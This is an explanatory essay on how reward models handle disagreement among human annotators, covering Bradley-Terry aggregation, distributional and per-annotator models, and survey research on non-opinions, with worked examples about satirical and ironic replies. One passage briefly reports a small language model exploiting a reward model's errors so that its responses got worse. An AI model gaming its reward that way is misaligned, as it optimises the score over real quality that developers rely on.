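where $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, or one half when $a$ and $b$ are the same response. The reason is fairly simple. At the minimum of the training loss, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from a small penalty on large scores. Raising a score raises the predicted wins, so the response with more actual wins must have the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

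Take the user who wants to send a furious midnight email. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer the satirical reply ("Sure, that always ends well"), by 0.1 on some scale of value, and 40% strongly prefer the plain list of risks, by 1. On average the satire is worse by 0.34:

$$0.6\times0.1-0.4\times1=-0.34$$

But it wins 60% of the votes, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher.

This assumes that annotators always choose the reply they value more, however small the difference. If they chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula instead, the first group would pick the satire 52% of the time and the second group 27%. The satire would then get 42% of the votes and lose by 0.31, close to the true average, because how consistently people choose a reply shows how strongly they prefer it. If the second group never chose the satire, the first group would have to choose it more than 83% of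 the time for it to win.

Other responses in the data can also change the order. Suppose the data also includes a curt "No", which the first group ranks last and the second group ranks between the plain reply and the satire. The plain reply now comes first, with a Borda count of 0.63 to the satire's 0.57, although 60% of annotators still prefer the satire. Borda count reflects how many responses people rank between two others, but not how strongly they prefer one to the other. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so Borda count becomes a majority vote unless the model generalizes from similar prompts.

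If hidden differences affect all responses in the same way, the learned order matches the order by average value. Satire probably doesn't meet this condition, because people's opinions of a joke vary more than their opinions of a list of risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so a developer who wants that order needs some record of how strong people's preferences are.

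### Mixing two labelling criteria

The same paper tested the effect of training one reward model on labels made under two different instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained models on each half and on both together, then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one.

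They also trained distributional reward models, which predict a spread of values for each response. One version predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve, and the other gives a probability to each of several fixed values. For the bell-curve version, the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

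where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a spread, a developer can rank responses by their average value or, more cautiously, by a value near the bottom of the range. The cautious scores below use the 1st percentile.

| Training labels and model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
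| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, fixed values, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, fixed values, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores did not help by itself. When answers were ranked by their average predicted score, both distributional models favoured harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The whole improvement came from the cautious score. That score suits safety, but it penalises any response that divides people, so it would also mark down a good joke.

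The spread can also show that a dataset mixes criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated $r^2$, the share of variation in reward that the responses explain. For the bell-curve model it was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the fixed-value model the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer would need data labelled under one known rule for comparison, because 0.53 came from mixed labels with the first model and from harmlessness labels alone with the second. They point out that annotators who interpret the same instructions differently may create such a mixture without anybody recording it.

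### How often preferences diverge, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how common divided preferences are, using individual annotations from two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a pair a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, for about 12,000 pairs. The paper counts a one-point difference between an annotator's ratings of the two responses as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

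They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. That was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, there were significant preferences on both sides. The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
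|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

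Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The researchers agreed moderately well on the causes (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 paper, found that annotators' consistency varies by degrees, with no separate group of careless annotators.

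The taxonomy has no category for irony. A satirical reply would probably count as a matter of taste, and a vague question as a prompt open to several readings. The taxonomy also describes what differs between the responses, not how annotators understood their task. If two annotators followed different rules on a pair of responses that also differed in length, the pair could easily end up under "length".

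### Decisive scores for divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and tested them on 500 new pairs per dataset. Bradley-Terry models favored one response about as strongly on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed about, even when trained on every annotator's label. On MultiPref, training on all labels instead of majority labels lowered the average probability the model gave its preferred response from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed which response was better, and from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were tied. The model became less confident in general without learning which pairs divide people.

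Models trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings behaved similarly. The average gap between two predicted ratings was 1.57 for agreed preferences, 1.22 for all diverging pairs, 1.34 for diverging pairs with significant preferences on both sides, and 0.86 for agreed ties.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows a reward model to predict 50% for pairs on which annotators split evenly, and that would be the best prediction if the model could recognise them. Recognising them in new text is probably difficult, because length and format, two of the most common causes of disagreement, also vary in many pairs that annotators agree about.

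### Predicting ties and strong preferences

Zhang and colleagues' own mean-variance model makes use of ties and the strength of preferences. It treats the difference between two rewards as a bell curve:

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned. It accounts for annotators judging similar responses alike. The model treats a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above that as a significant preference for A. The same limits apply to B with the signs reversed. Training fits the predicted shares of these five labels to the annotators' actual shares.

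Suppose two pairs of responses each have an average difference of 0. For a pair with a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 90% ties. For a pair with a standard deviation of 2, it predicts only 20% ties and a 23% chance of a significant preference on each side. A Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same 50% preference probability.

The strength labels could also correct the order in the satire example. If its values were on this scale, the 60% who favour the satire by 0.1 would call the pair a tie, and the 40% who favour the plain reply by 1 would report a slight preference. The learned mean would then be higher for the plain reply. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that counted each tie as half a win for each reply would also rank the plain reply first. A mean-variance model trained only on forced choices would still rank the satire first, because the correction comes from the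 strength labels and not from modelling the variance.

HelpSteer2 also trains a classification model that predicts the share of annotators giving a response each rating from 1 to 5. The model ranks responses by expected rating and flags a response as divisive if ratings of both 1 and 5 are likely.

The next table shows how often each model agreed with individual annotators' preferences, and its AUROC for detecting divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a divided pair above one that isn't divided (0.5 for guessing). For the single-score models, a smaller gap between a pair's two rewards counted as a sign of division.

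| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Rating regression, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Rating regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
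| Mean-variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because they also give a small gap to pairs that everyone considers equal. The new models detected division better with little or no loss of accuracy, but even 0.648 is modest. In HelpSteer2, 15% of pairs have significant preferences on both sides. If a developer used the classification model to flag that share of the dataset, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be divided, compared with 15% of a random selection. This estimate assumes that the model's scores for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Small panels explain part of the modest result, as they did for sarcasm and sexism labels.

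The detector can still help researchers choose which prompts to read. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench and then read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some answers complied with a request and others refused, and the benchmark's language-model judge always preferred compliance. Another eight were underspecified. In six of those, a chatbot asked the user for clarification, and it lost in five of them.

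### Giving the spread a fixed scale

The poor results for the earlier mean-variance training may have a mathematical cause. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that win-or-lose comparisons can't determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the values could be doubled for some prompts and not others. A large standard deviation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is divisive. With Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5, doubling would change the predictions, which may be one reason their version worked better.

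Fang and colleagues' solution is to ask two further questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the questions correspond to rewards of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people answer yes, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

On a scale where a reply counts as acceptable above 0 and good above 1, a satirical reply and a plain one both have a mean score of 1.0 if half of readers consider each good and scores are normally distributed. If 70% of readers find the satire acceptable and 98% find the plain reply acceptable, the standard deviation is 1.9 for the satire and 0.5 for the plain reply.

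In their experiments, however, the answers came from scores that an existing reward model or language-model judges gave each response. The learned spread therefore partly reflects how those scores vary among similar responses, not how people vary. The scores also added information about quality. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 73.2% without the two questions to between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. On a second benchmark, two of the new versions scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels.

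Fang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a small language model, and scored its responses with another reward model instead of human judges. The responses soon got worse with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels and with the mean-variance model that lacked the two questions, because the language model exploited their errors. Quality held up better with the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, so keeping the vote shares may help even when the reward is a single number.

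### Rewards with several peaks

A bell curve has one peak, so it puts the most probable reward in the middle even if half the annotators love a response and half hate it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that divided ratings are common. In HelpSteer2, 28% of responses had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, by contrast, annotators agreed completely on which response was more harmless in 87% of pairs.

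Their model uses diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. It starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, to produce a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can cluster around several values.

By all three measures of distance, the model's rewards for helpfulness were closer to people's ratings than a fixed distribution used for every response, but its rewards for correctness were closer by only one measure. The model's reward distribution had several peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Treating several peaks as a sign of a polarised response corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, similar to the classification model's result, although the tests differ.

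The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of helpfulness comparisons the model was least certain about, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average score, without discarding anything, improved the choice of responses by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

Results from the version trained on comparisons require more caution. Its training data contained no ratings, so the researchers assigned targets a fixed distance apart and centred on zero, whatever the strength of the preference. Two peaks could then appear simply because similar responses sometimes win and sometimes lose.

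### Margins that depend on disagreement

A developer with only one vote per pair can keep a single score and change how far apart training pushes the two responses. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times and used the votes to set a margin:

$$m=\frac{|k-5|}{5},\qquad L=-\log\sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m\right)$$

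Here $k$ is the number of votes for one of the responses and $\sigma$ is again the sigmoid function. A 5–5 split gives a margin of 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. The loss is smaller if the chosen response leads by more than the margin.

At the minimum of this loss, the margin mainly widens the gaps on pairs where annotators agree. If annotators prefer one kind of response 60% of the time and the ten judgements split the same way, the learned gap rises from 0.41 to 0.45. With a 90% preference, it rises from 2.20 to 2.91. The response the majority prefers still scores higher in both cases, so a margin can't correct the order in the satire example.

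To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, it stayed at 0.80. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because results got worse on two of the six source datasets and each dataset contributed only 25 pairs.

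### Separate outputs for annotators and groups

Distributional models and margins treat annotators as interchangeable. If a project has recorded who gave each label, it can instead train one output per annotator on top of a shared model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this for rewards with fewer parameters. It learns a small set of reward functions $V_1,\dots,V_K$ and gives annotator $n$ a weighted average of them:

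$$r_n(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{nk}V_k(x,y)$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) handles new annotators by inferring a person's reward function from a few example preferences. These methods may matter more for projects with many annotators. In *PrefMoE*, a 2026 study of simulated control tasks without text, a model with several specialised parts did no better than a single shared model when there were 10 annotators, but did clearly better when there were 100.

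Many annotators label too little text to train a separate output for each of them. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore group annotators who tend to agree. They calculate kappa for each pair of annotators on the texts both have labelled, run a standard clustering algorithm on these scores, and train one output per cluster on that cluster's majority labels. In their Nigerian Pidgin data, eleven annotators formed three clusters.

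Belay and colleagues report that clusters gave better classification than majority voting or individual annotators across 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They scored the models against majority labels, though, so the improvement doesn't show that the clusters preserved minority views. They also based the number of clusters on the smallest number of labels per text, which may not match the number of viewpoints. The models were text classifiers, and the method hasn't been tested on reward models.

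Without annotators' identities, a developer can still train several reward functions to match the votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires the share of functions that prefer a response to equal the share of annotators who do. If annotators split 60–40, three out of five functions should prefer the majority's choice. The method adds functions one at a time, training each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four functions matched the votes better than any single function that picks one response outright in each pair. A single Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% would match the 60–40 vote just as well, so the advantage of several functions is that each can represent a consistent point of view.

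These points of view need not belong to real groups. If 60% of annotators choose the satirical reply to one prompt and 60% choose it for another, the two majorities may be the same people or largely different ones. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many such arrangements could produce the same vote shares. Small panels also add uncertainty because a 2–1 vote may come from a difference in standards or from one person's misreading, as *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) observes about hate speech labels.

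### When the hidden difference is a labelling rule

Suppose three annotators follow the literal rule and reject the satirical reply as bad advice, while two follow the intended-meaning rule and prefer it for its humour. No published experiment appears to have tested these models on such a split, but their designs indicate what each could learn:

| Model | What it could learn | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
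| Bradley-Terry on all labels | The satire wins 40% of the time | Every annotator's vote |
| Mean-variance | Opinions of the pair vary widely | Several votes per pair, with ties and strength |
| Classification or diffusion | The satire gets both high and low ratings | Ratings of single responses |
| Margin from synthetic votes | Probably little | One human vote per pair and a language model |
| Several functions matched to votes | Two functions in five prefer the satire | Vote shares |
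| One output per annotator | Which annotators prefer satire | Identities and many labels per person |
| One output per cluster | The two rules, if the clusters match them | Identities and texts that annotators share |

The synthetic votes are a poor guide here because one language model casts all ten. If it consistently takes the text literally, all ten votes will agree, and a pair that divides the human annotators will get the largest margin.

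Distributional models are even less informative when the labels come from users' remarks. Each remark is labeled as praise or complaint, so the spread of the labels depends only on the share of praise. In the earlier example with responses X and Y, the same mix of three literal and two intended-meaning annotators recorded 42% praise for Y. A model would learn the same 42% if all five had followed one rule and 42% of users had been pleased. Separate outputs for each annotator could distinguish these cases. The literal annotators' outputs would rank Y first and the others' would rank X first, so the developer could see that the ranking depends on the rule.

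Finding the two groups by clustering requires annotators to label many of the same remarks. In that example, 11% of the remarks were ironic praise. If annotators also mislabel 10% of all remarks at random, two people who follow the same rule would have a kappa of about 0.63, and two who follow different rules about 0.50. With 200 shared remarks, the standard error of each kappa is about 0.06, so the groups would only begin to separate. With 20, it is about 0.19, which would hide the difference. If only 1% of the remarks were ironic praise, annotators would need roughly a hundred times as many shared remarks.

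A short test would take much less work. If every annotator labels 20 remarks that are clearly ironic praise, and all make random mistakes at a rate of 10%, those who follow the literal rule should mark about 18 as praise and the others about 2. The developer could then group the annotators by rule before training any reward model.

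## Which disagreements to keep and which to resolve

A developer who knows which annotators followed which rule can either train a reward model that represents both groups or choose one rule and have everyone relabel. The general argument for each option depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Two arguments and their premises

The argument for keeping disagreement is that people's preferences differ, that a model serving those people should reflect the differences, and that a single label hides them. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* defends this view and extends it to cases where two readings of a text are both plausible. *PluriHarms* (2026) provides some evidence that preferences differ. In that study, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts. Their education and their experience of toxic content, combined with the prompt's topic, explained part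 of their disagreement.

The argument for resolving disagreement rests on the premise that annotators understand the task differently. If the purpose of the labels determines which understanding is right, a developer who keeps the conflicting labels keeps a measurement error. The argument fits the three annotators who label "Great, another answer that ignores my question" as praise and the two who label it as a complaint, because all five may agree that the user was annoyed and differ only in how they understand the task.

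The first argument is weaker than it looks when annotators label users' remarks, because they are estimating somebody else's opinion. The users' preferences are the ones that matter, and a developer captures differences among them by collecting remarks from many users. Disagreement among annotators adds uncertainty about one user's opinion, not another point of view. When annotators judge responses, they usually report their own preferences, so their disagreement can be worth keeping if they have preferences and are answering the same question.

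The second argument works only when the purpose is specific enough to determine which reading to use. For example, "Find out whether the user was satisfied" determines how to label sarcastic praise, but "Choose the more helpful response" leaves open whether a good joke counts as help.

### Four causes of disagreement

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort annotators' answers by what produced them. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A "constructed preference" is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A "measurement artifact" comes from a fault in the task or a misunderstanding of it. The remaining category is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

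Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange twice, with results at least 15 points apart, and classified each by hand:

| Cause | Example | Scores from one person | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
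| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Fault of the instrument | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement | 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it and keep differences between people |

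The counts are weak evidence of how common each cause is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers and used the type of content to help decide the cause. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them, but carelessness would produce the same scores.

### What surveys show about "don't know"

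The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked random. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later work suggesting that people answer even when they have no opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Survey researchers disagree about whether a "don't know" option is a good remedy. Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys and found that the option appealed most to people with the least education. They concluded that it lets people who have opinions skip the effort of working them out, so a survey loses answers without gaining data quality. Many survey organisations stopped offering it.

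Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested that advice online with 4,810 Americans. They asked everyone about eight policies and randomly gave half the participants a "don't know" option. One participant, asked about the estate tax a second time without the option, wrote to complain that any answer would be "forced and therefore invalid."

The option to give no opinion increased non-answers, especially among people who knew little about politics. People who had the option and still gave an opinion were more confident in their answers. The option changed the estimated balance of opinion on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points, but it substantially changed the estimated differences between groups on demanding questions.

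An annotation project that forces answers could have the same problem. Suppose 60% of annotators have an opinion about a response, and 80% of them like it. If the others guess at random, 68% of the labels are positive and the reward is 0.75 instead of 1.39. A model that represents disagreement would also treat 32% of annotators as disliking the response, when 12% do. If one group of annotators knows less about the subject and guesses more, its labels will differ from another group's even if their informed opinions are the same.

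Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving annotators an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, recording how often they use it and not penalising them for using it. The survey results suggest that the option matters most for obscure or vague texts. On easy texts, it may mainly save annotators some effort.

### Checking whether annotators agree with themselves

Asking the same question again is the simplest way to look for missing or unstable opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues relied mainly on existing data, looking in PRISM and *PluriHarms* for similar prompts that one person had rated more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in *PluriHarms*.

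The PRISM figure may count some justified score differences as inconsistencies, because similar prompts can have different responses. Of 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical responses. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covered far more pairs and found 55% inconsistent, so the rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count.

*PluriHarms* compared seven pairs of prompts, three of which a single researcher judged to be the same request in different words. On those three pairs, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request about boron levels.

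The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the *PluriHarms* prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but the details support smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

To label each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, and filtering out inconsistent annotators would flip about 11% of the labels.

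Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency for this test is also debatable. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy prompt as harmful therefore scores as more consistent than someone who distinguishes harmless privacy questions from dangerous ones. This could partly explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings, and filtering out inconsistent annotators might remove some of the more careful ones. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

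### Why a different convention passes the check

An annotator who always follows the literal rule will label "Great, another answer that ignores my question" as praise today and next month. The labels are stable, but the annotator is answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues say explicitly that consistency checks can't detect this. Their example is the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

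Stable patterns across many texts don't show why annotators disagree either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical method that separates the difficulty of each text from annotators' lasting tendencies and from patterns of agreement between particular annotators. In its case study, these tendencies and agreement patterns explained more of the disagreement than text difficulty did. The paper interprets them as real human variation, but two annotators who share a labelling rule would produce the same pattern as two who share a value.

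Filtering out annotators who label the same remark inconsistently could even favour the wrong rule. Suppose annotators who follow the literal rule mislabel 5% of ironic remarks, and those who follow the intended-meaning rule miss the irony in 30%. If each attempt is independent, the first group repeats its label 91% of the time and the second 58%. A developer who tested annotators on ironic remarks and required 80% consistency would keep only those who follow the literal rule. The difference would be smaller in practice, because people tend to miss the same irony twice and most remarks aren't ironic.

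Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal that they follow different conventions. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied explanations for judgements about whether one sentence implies another. Annotators whose explanations used the same type of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label. In a similar dataset, however, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that about 13% of items had annotators who chose the same label but understood the text differently. A developer who investigates only disputed items would miss these differences.

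### Reasons for choices that people never made

The reasons people give for a choice don't always reliably reflect how they made it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowdworkers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of each worker's choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked why it was better. The workers didn't object in 91% of the 200 swaps.

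In one case, a participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

In 34.5% of the swaps, the written reasons fitted the response the person had originally chosen, in 21% they fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% they were too general to match to either. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. Wu never asked people to choose again, so the experiment shows how poorly they monitor their choices but not how often they would change them. If a developer suspects that annotators are using two different labelling rules, stating a rule and checking whether the labels change is safer than relying on explanations alone.

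Wu also tested how unstable labels would affect a reward model by randomly reversing some labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a small model, while a larger model needed 33% for the same effect. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 percentage points for the small model when 10% were reversed. As with the random mistakes discussed earlier, the gaps shrink well before the model changes which response it scores higher. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore overlook many labels from people with no opinion.

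Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Annotators are probably least sure about close pairs, but they would get about half of them right by guessing, so the test overstates the danger.

### Resolving disagreement in practice

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) resolved disagreement in two steps when they built the *Omni-Reward* benchmark for reward models. Annotators first wrote an explicit criterion for each comparison, such as whether a response strongly discourages unethical behaviour. Three doctoral students then labelled every pair by its criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the original samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three students could not reach a consensus.

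Stating a criterion resolves disagreements that arise because annotators are judging different things. But about one in five of the samples with an acceptable criterion still ended without a consensus (15 of the remaining 77 percentage points). Some of those criteria were presumably still unclear, but other samples may have exposed real differences in judgement, and discarding every sample without a consensus removes both kinds. The researchers applied this filter to the benchmark, not to the training data for their own reward models. The benchmark therefore can't show how a model handles cases where people disagree even under a stated criterion.

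Their reward models also suggest an alternative to keeping or resolving a disagreement. The models receive the criterion as part of their input, so the same pair can have one winner for humour and another for sound advice. This lets a developer or user set a labelling rule that would otherwise be hidden context. When the researchers left the examples with written criteria out of the training data, accuracy on the benchmark, with ties included, fell from 65.4% to 58.7%.

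### Sorting the three examples

No published study appears to have tested an ironic remark, a vague remark and a satirical response in this way. The table gives the results one would expect if the likeliest cause is the right one:

| | Ask annotators again | State the rule | Ask the author | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, another answer that ignores my question" | Same answers | Split closes | Settles the label | Choose one rule and relabel |
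| "Hm, okay" | Answers change | Split remains | Settles some cases | Label as unknown |
| "Sure, that always ends well" | Mostly the same answers | Split partly closes | Doesn't help | Keep the split that remains |

To test why annotators disagree about the ironic remark, a developer could have them all relabel it, telling a random half to label whether the user was satisfied and giving the other half no new instructions. If the disagreement disappears only in the first half, it arose because annotators were following different rules. In that case, the intended-meaning rule is the better choice, because the reward is supposed to reflect satisfaction.

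If the split remains, some annotators may not recognise the sarcasm. More annotators would help measure this, and *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) found that labels became stable with about 7 to 10 annotators. A stable label can still be wrong, because a large panel that mostly follows the literal rule would label the text as praise. Asking a sample of users what they meant is the better check. A soft label is reasonable for any remaining doubt, as long as the developer treats it as uncertainty about what the user meant and not as two preferences to satisfy.

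If an annotator calls a vague remark like "Hm, okay" praise in one session and a complaint in the next, there is no stable judgement to preserve. A clearer rule can't supply evidence that the text lacks, so the developer should let annotators choose "unknown" and estimate how positive or negative such remarks are by asking some of the users who wrote them. Some users will have no opinion either, and their answers should stay "unknown".

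Annotators might give stable but different answers, with one always reading a text as polite and another always reading it as disappointed. That would suggest they have different thresholds for what counts as evidence. A rule such as "choose a side only if you could point to the words that support it" might then resolve the disagreement, mostly by changing labels to "unknown".

Suppose annotators are judging a satirical reply to someone who wants to send a furious midnight email. A language model wrote the reply, so asking the author what it meant won't help. The developer can first explain that annotators should judge the reply by its intended meaning. Those who had rejected it as literal bad advice may now accept it as a warning. Others will understand the joke and still not want it from an assistant. If they say so again weeks later, in answer to a differently worded question, their objection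 is a genuine preference.

The developer should keep this remaining disagreement by using individual labels and one of the models that can represent it. Alternatively, a reward model could take the desired tone as an input. If annotators' answers change with the wording of the question, they are probably forming their preferences on the spot. It would then be better to ask them separately whether the reply is funny and whether it would help, and let the developer decide how much each counts.

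### Costs and objections

Repeating questions is fairly cheap. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20, the consistency estimate for someone who is 80% consistent has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to find annotators who answer almost at random, but not to rank the others.

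Detecting different interpretations is part of their most expensive level of testing, which includes interviews and comparisons between groups and adds at least 50% to the cost. A small experiment with a stated rule would cost much less, but it would test only the rules the developer has thought of.

This sorting is still necessary even if a reward model can estimate how noisy each annotator is. Those estimates may work for people who guess, but they don't help with an annotator who follows the literal rule, whose answers contain little noise. Inattention may explain some inconsistent scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they also occur among annotators who pass attention checks. The cause affects how to treat an annotator's other answers. They are suspect if the annotator was careless, but may be useful if the annotator was careful and had no opinion about "Hello".

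The most serious risk is that a stated rule hides a legitimate minority view. The detailed hate speech guidelines from Röttger and colleagues produced far more agreement than asking people for their own views, without needing to change anyone's views. So when a rule ends a disagreement, it shows that annotators can follow the rule, but not whether they had disagreed because of a misunderstanding or because of their values. If a guideline tells annotators to always prefer the safest advice, all five may choose the plain reply to the midnight email, and the data will not show that two of them would rather have had the joke.

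The minority can also be right. In the example of the ironic remark, the two annotators who recognise the complaint are outvoted, and so are readers who understand a joke because they share its author's background. If the guidelines state that annotators should label the intended meaning, these readers' labels count as correct. They would count as mistakes under a rule to label the text as most people would read it.

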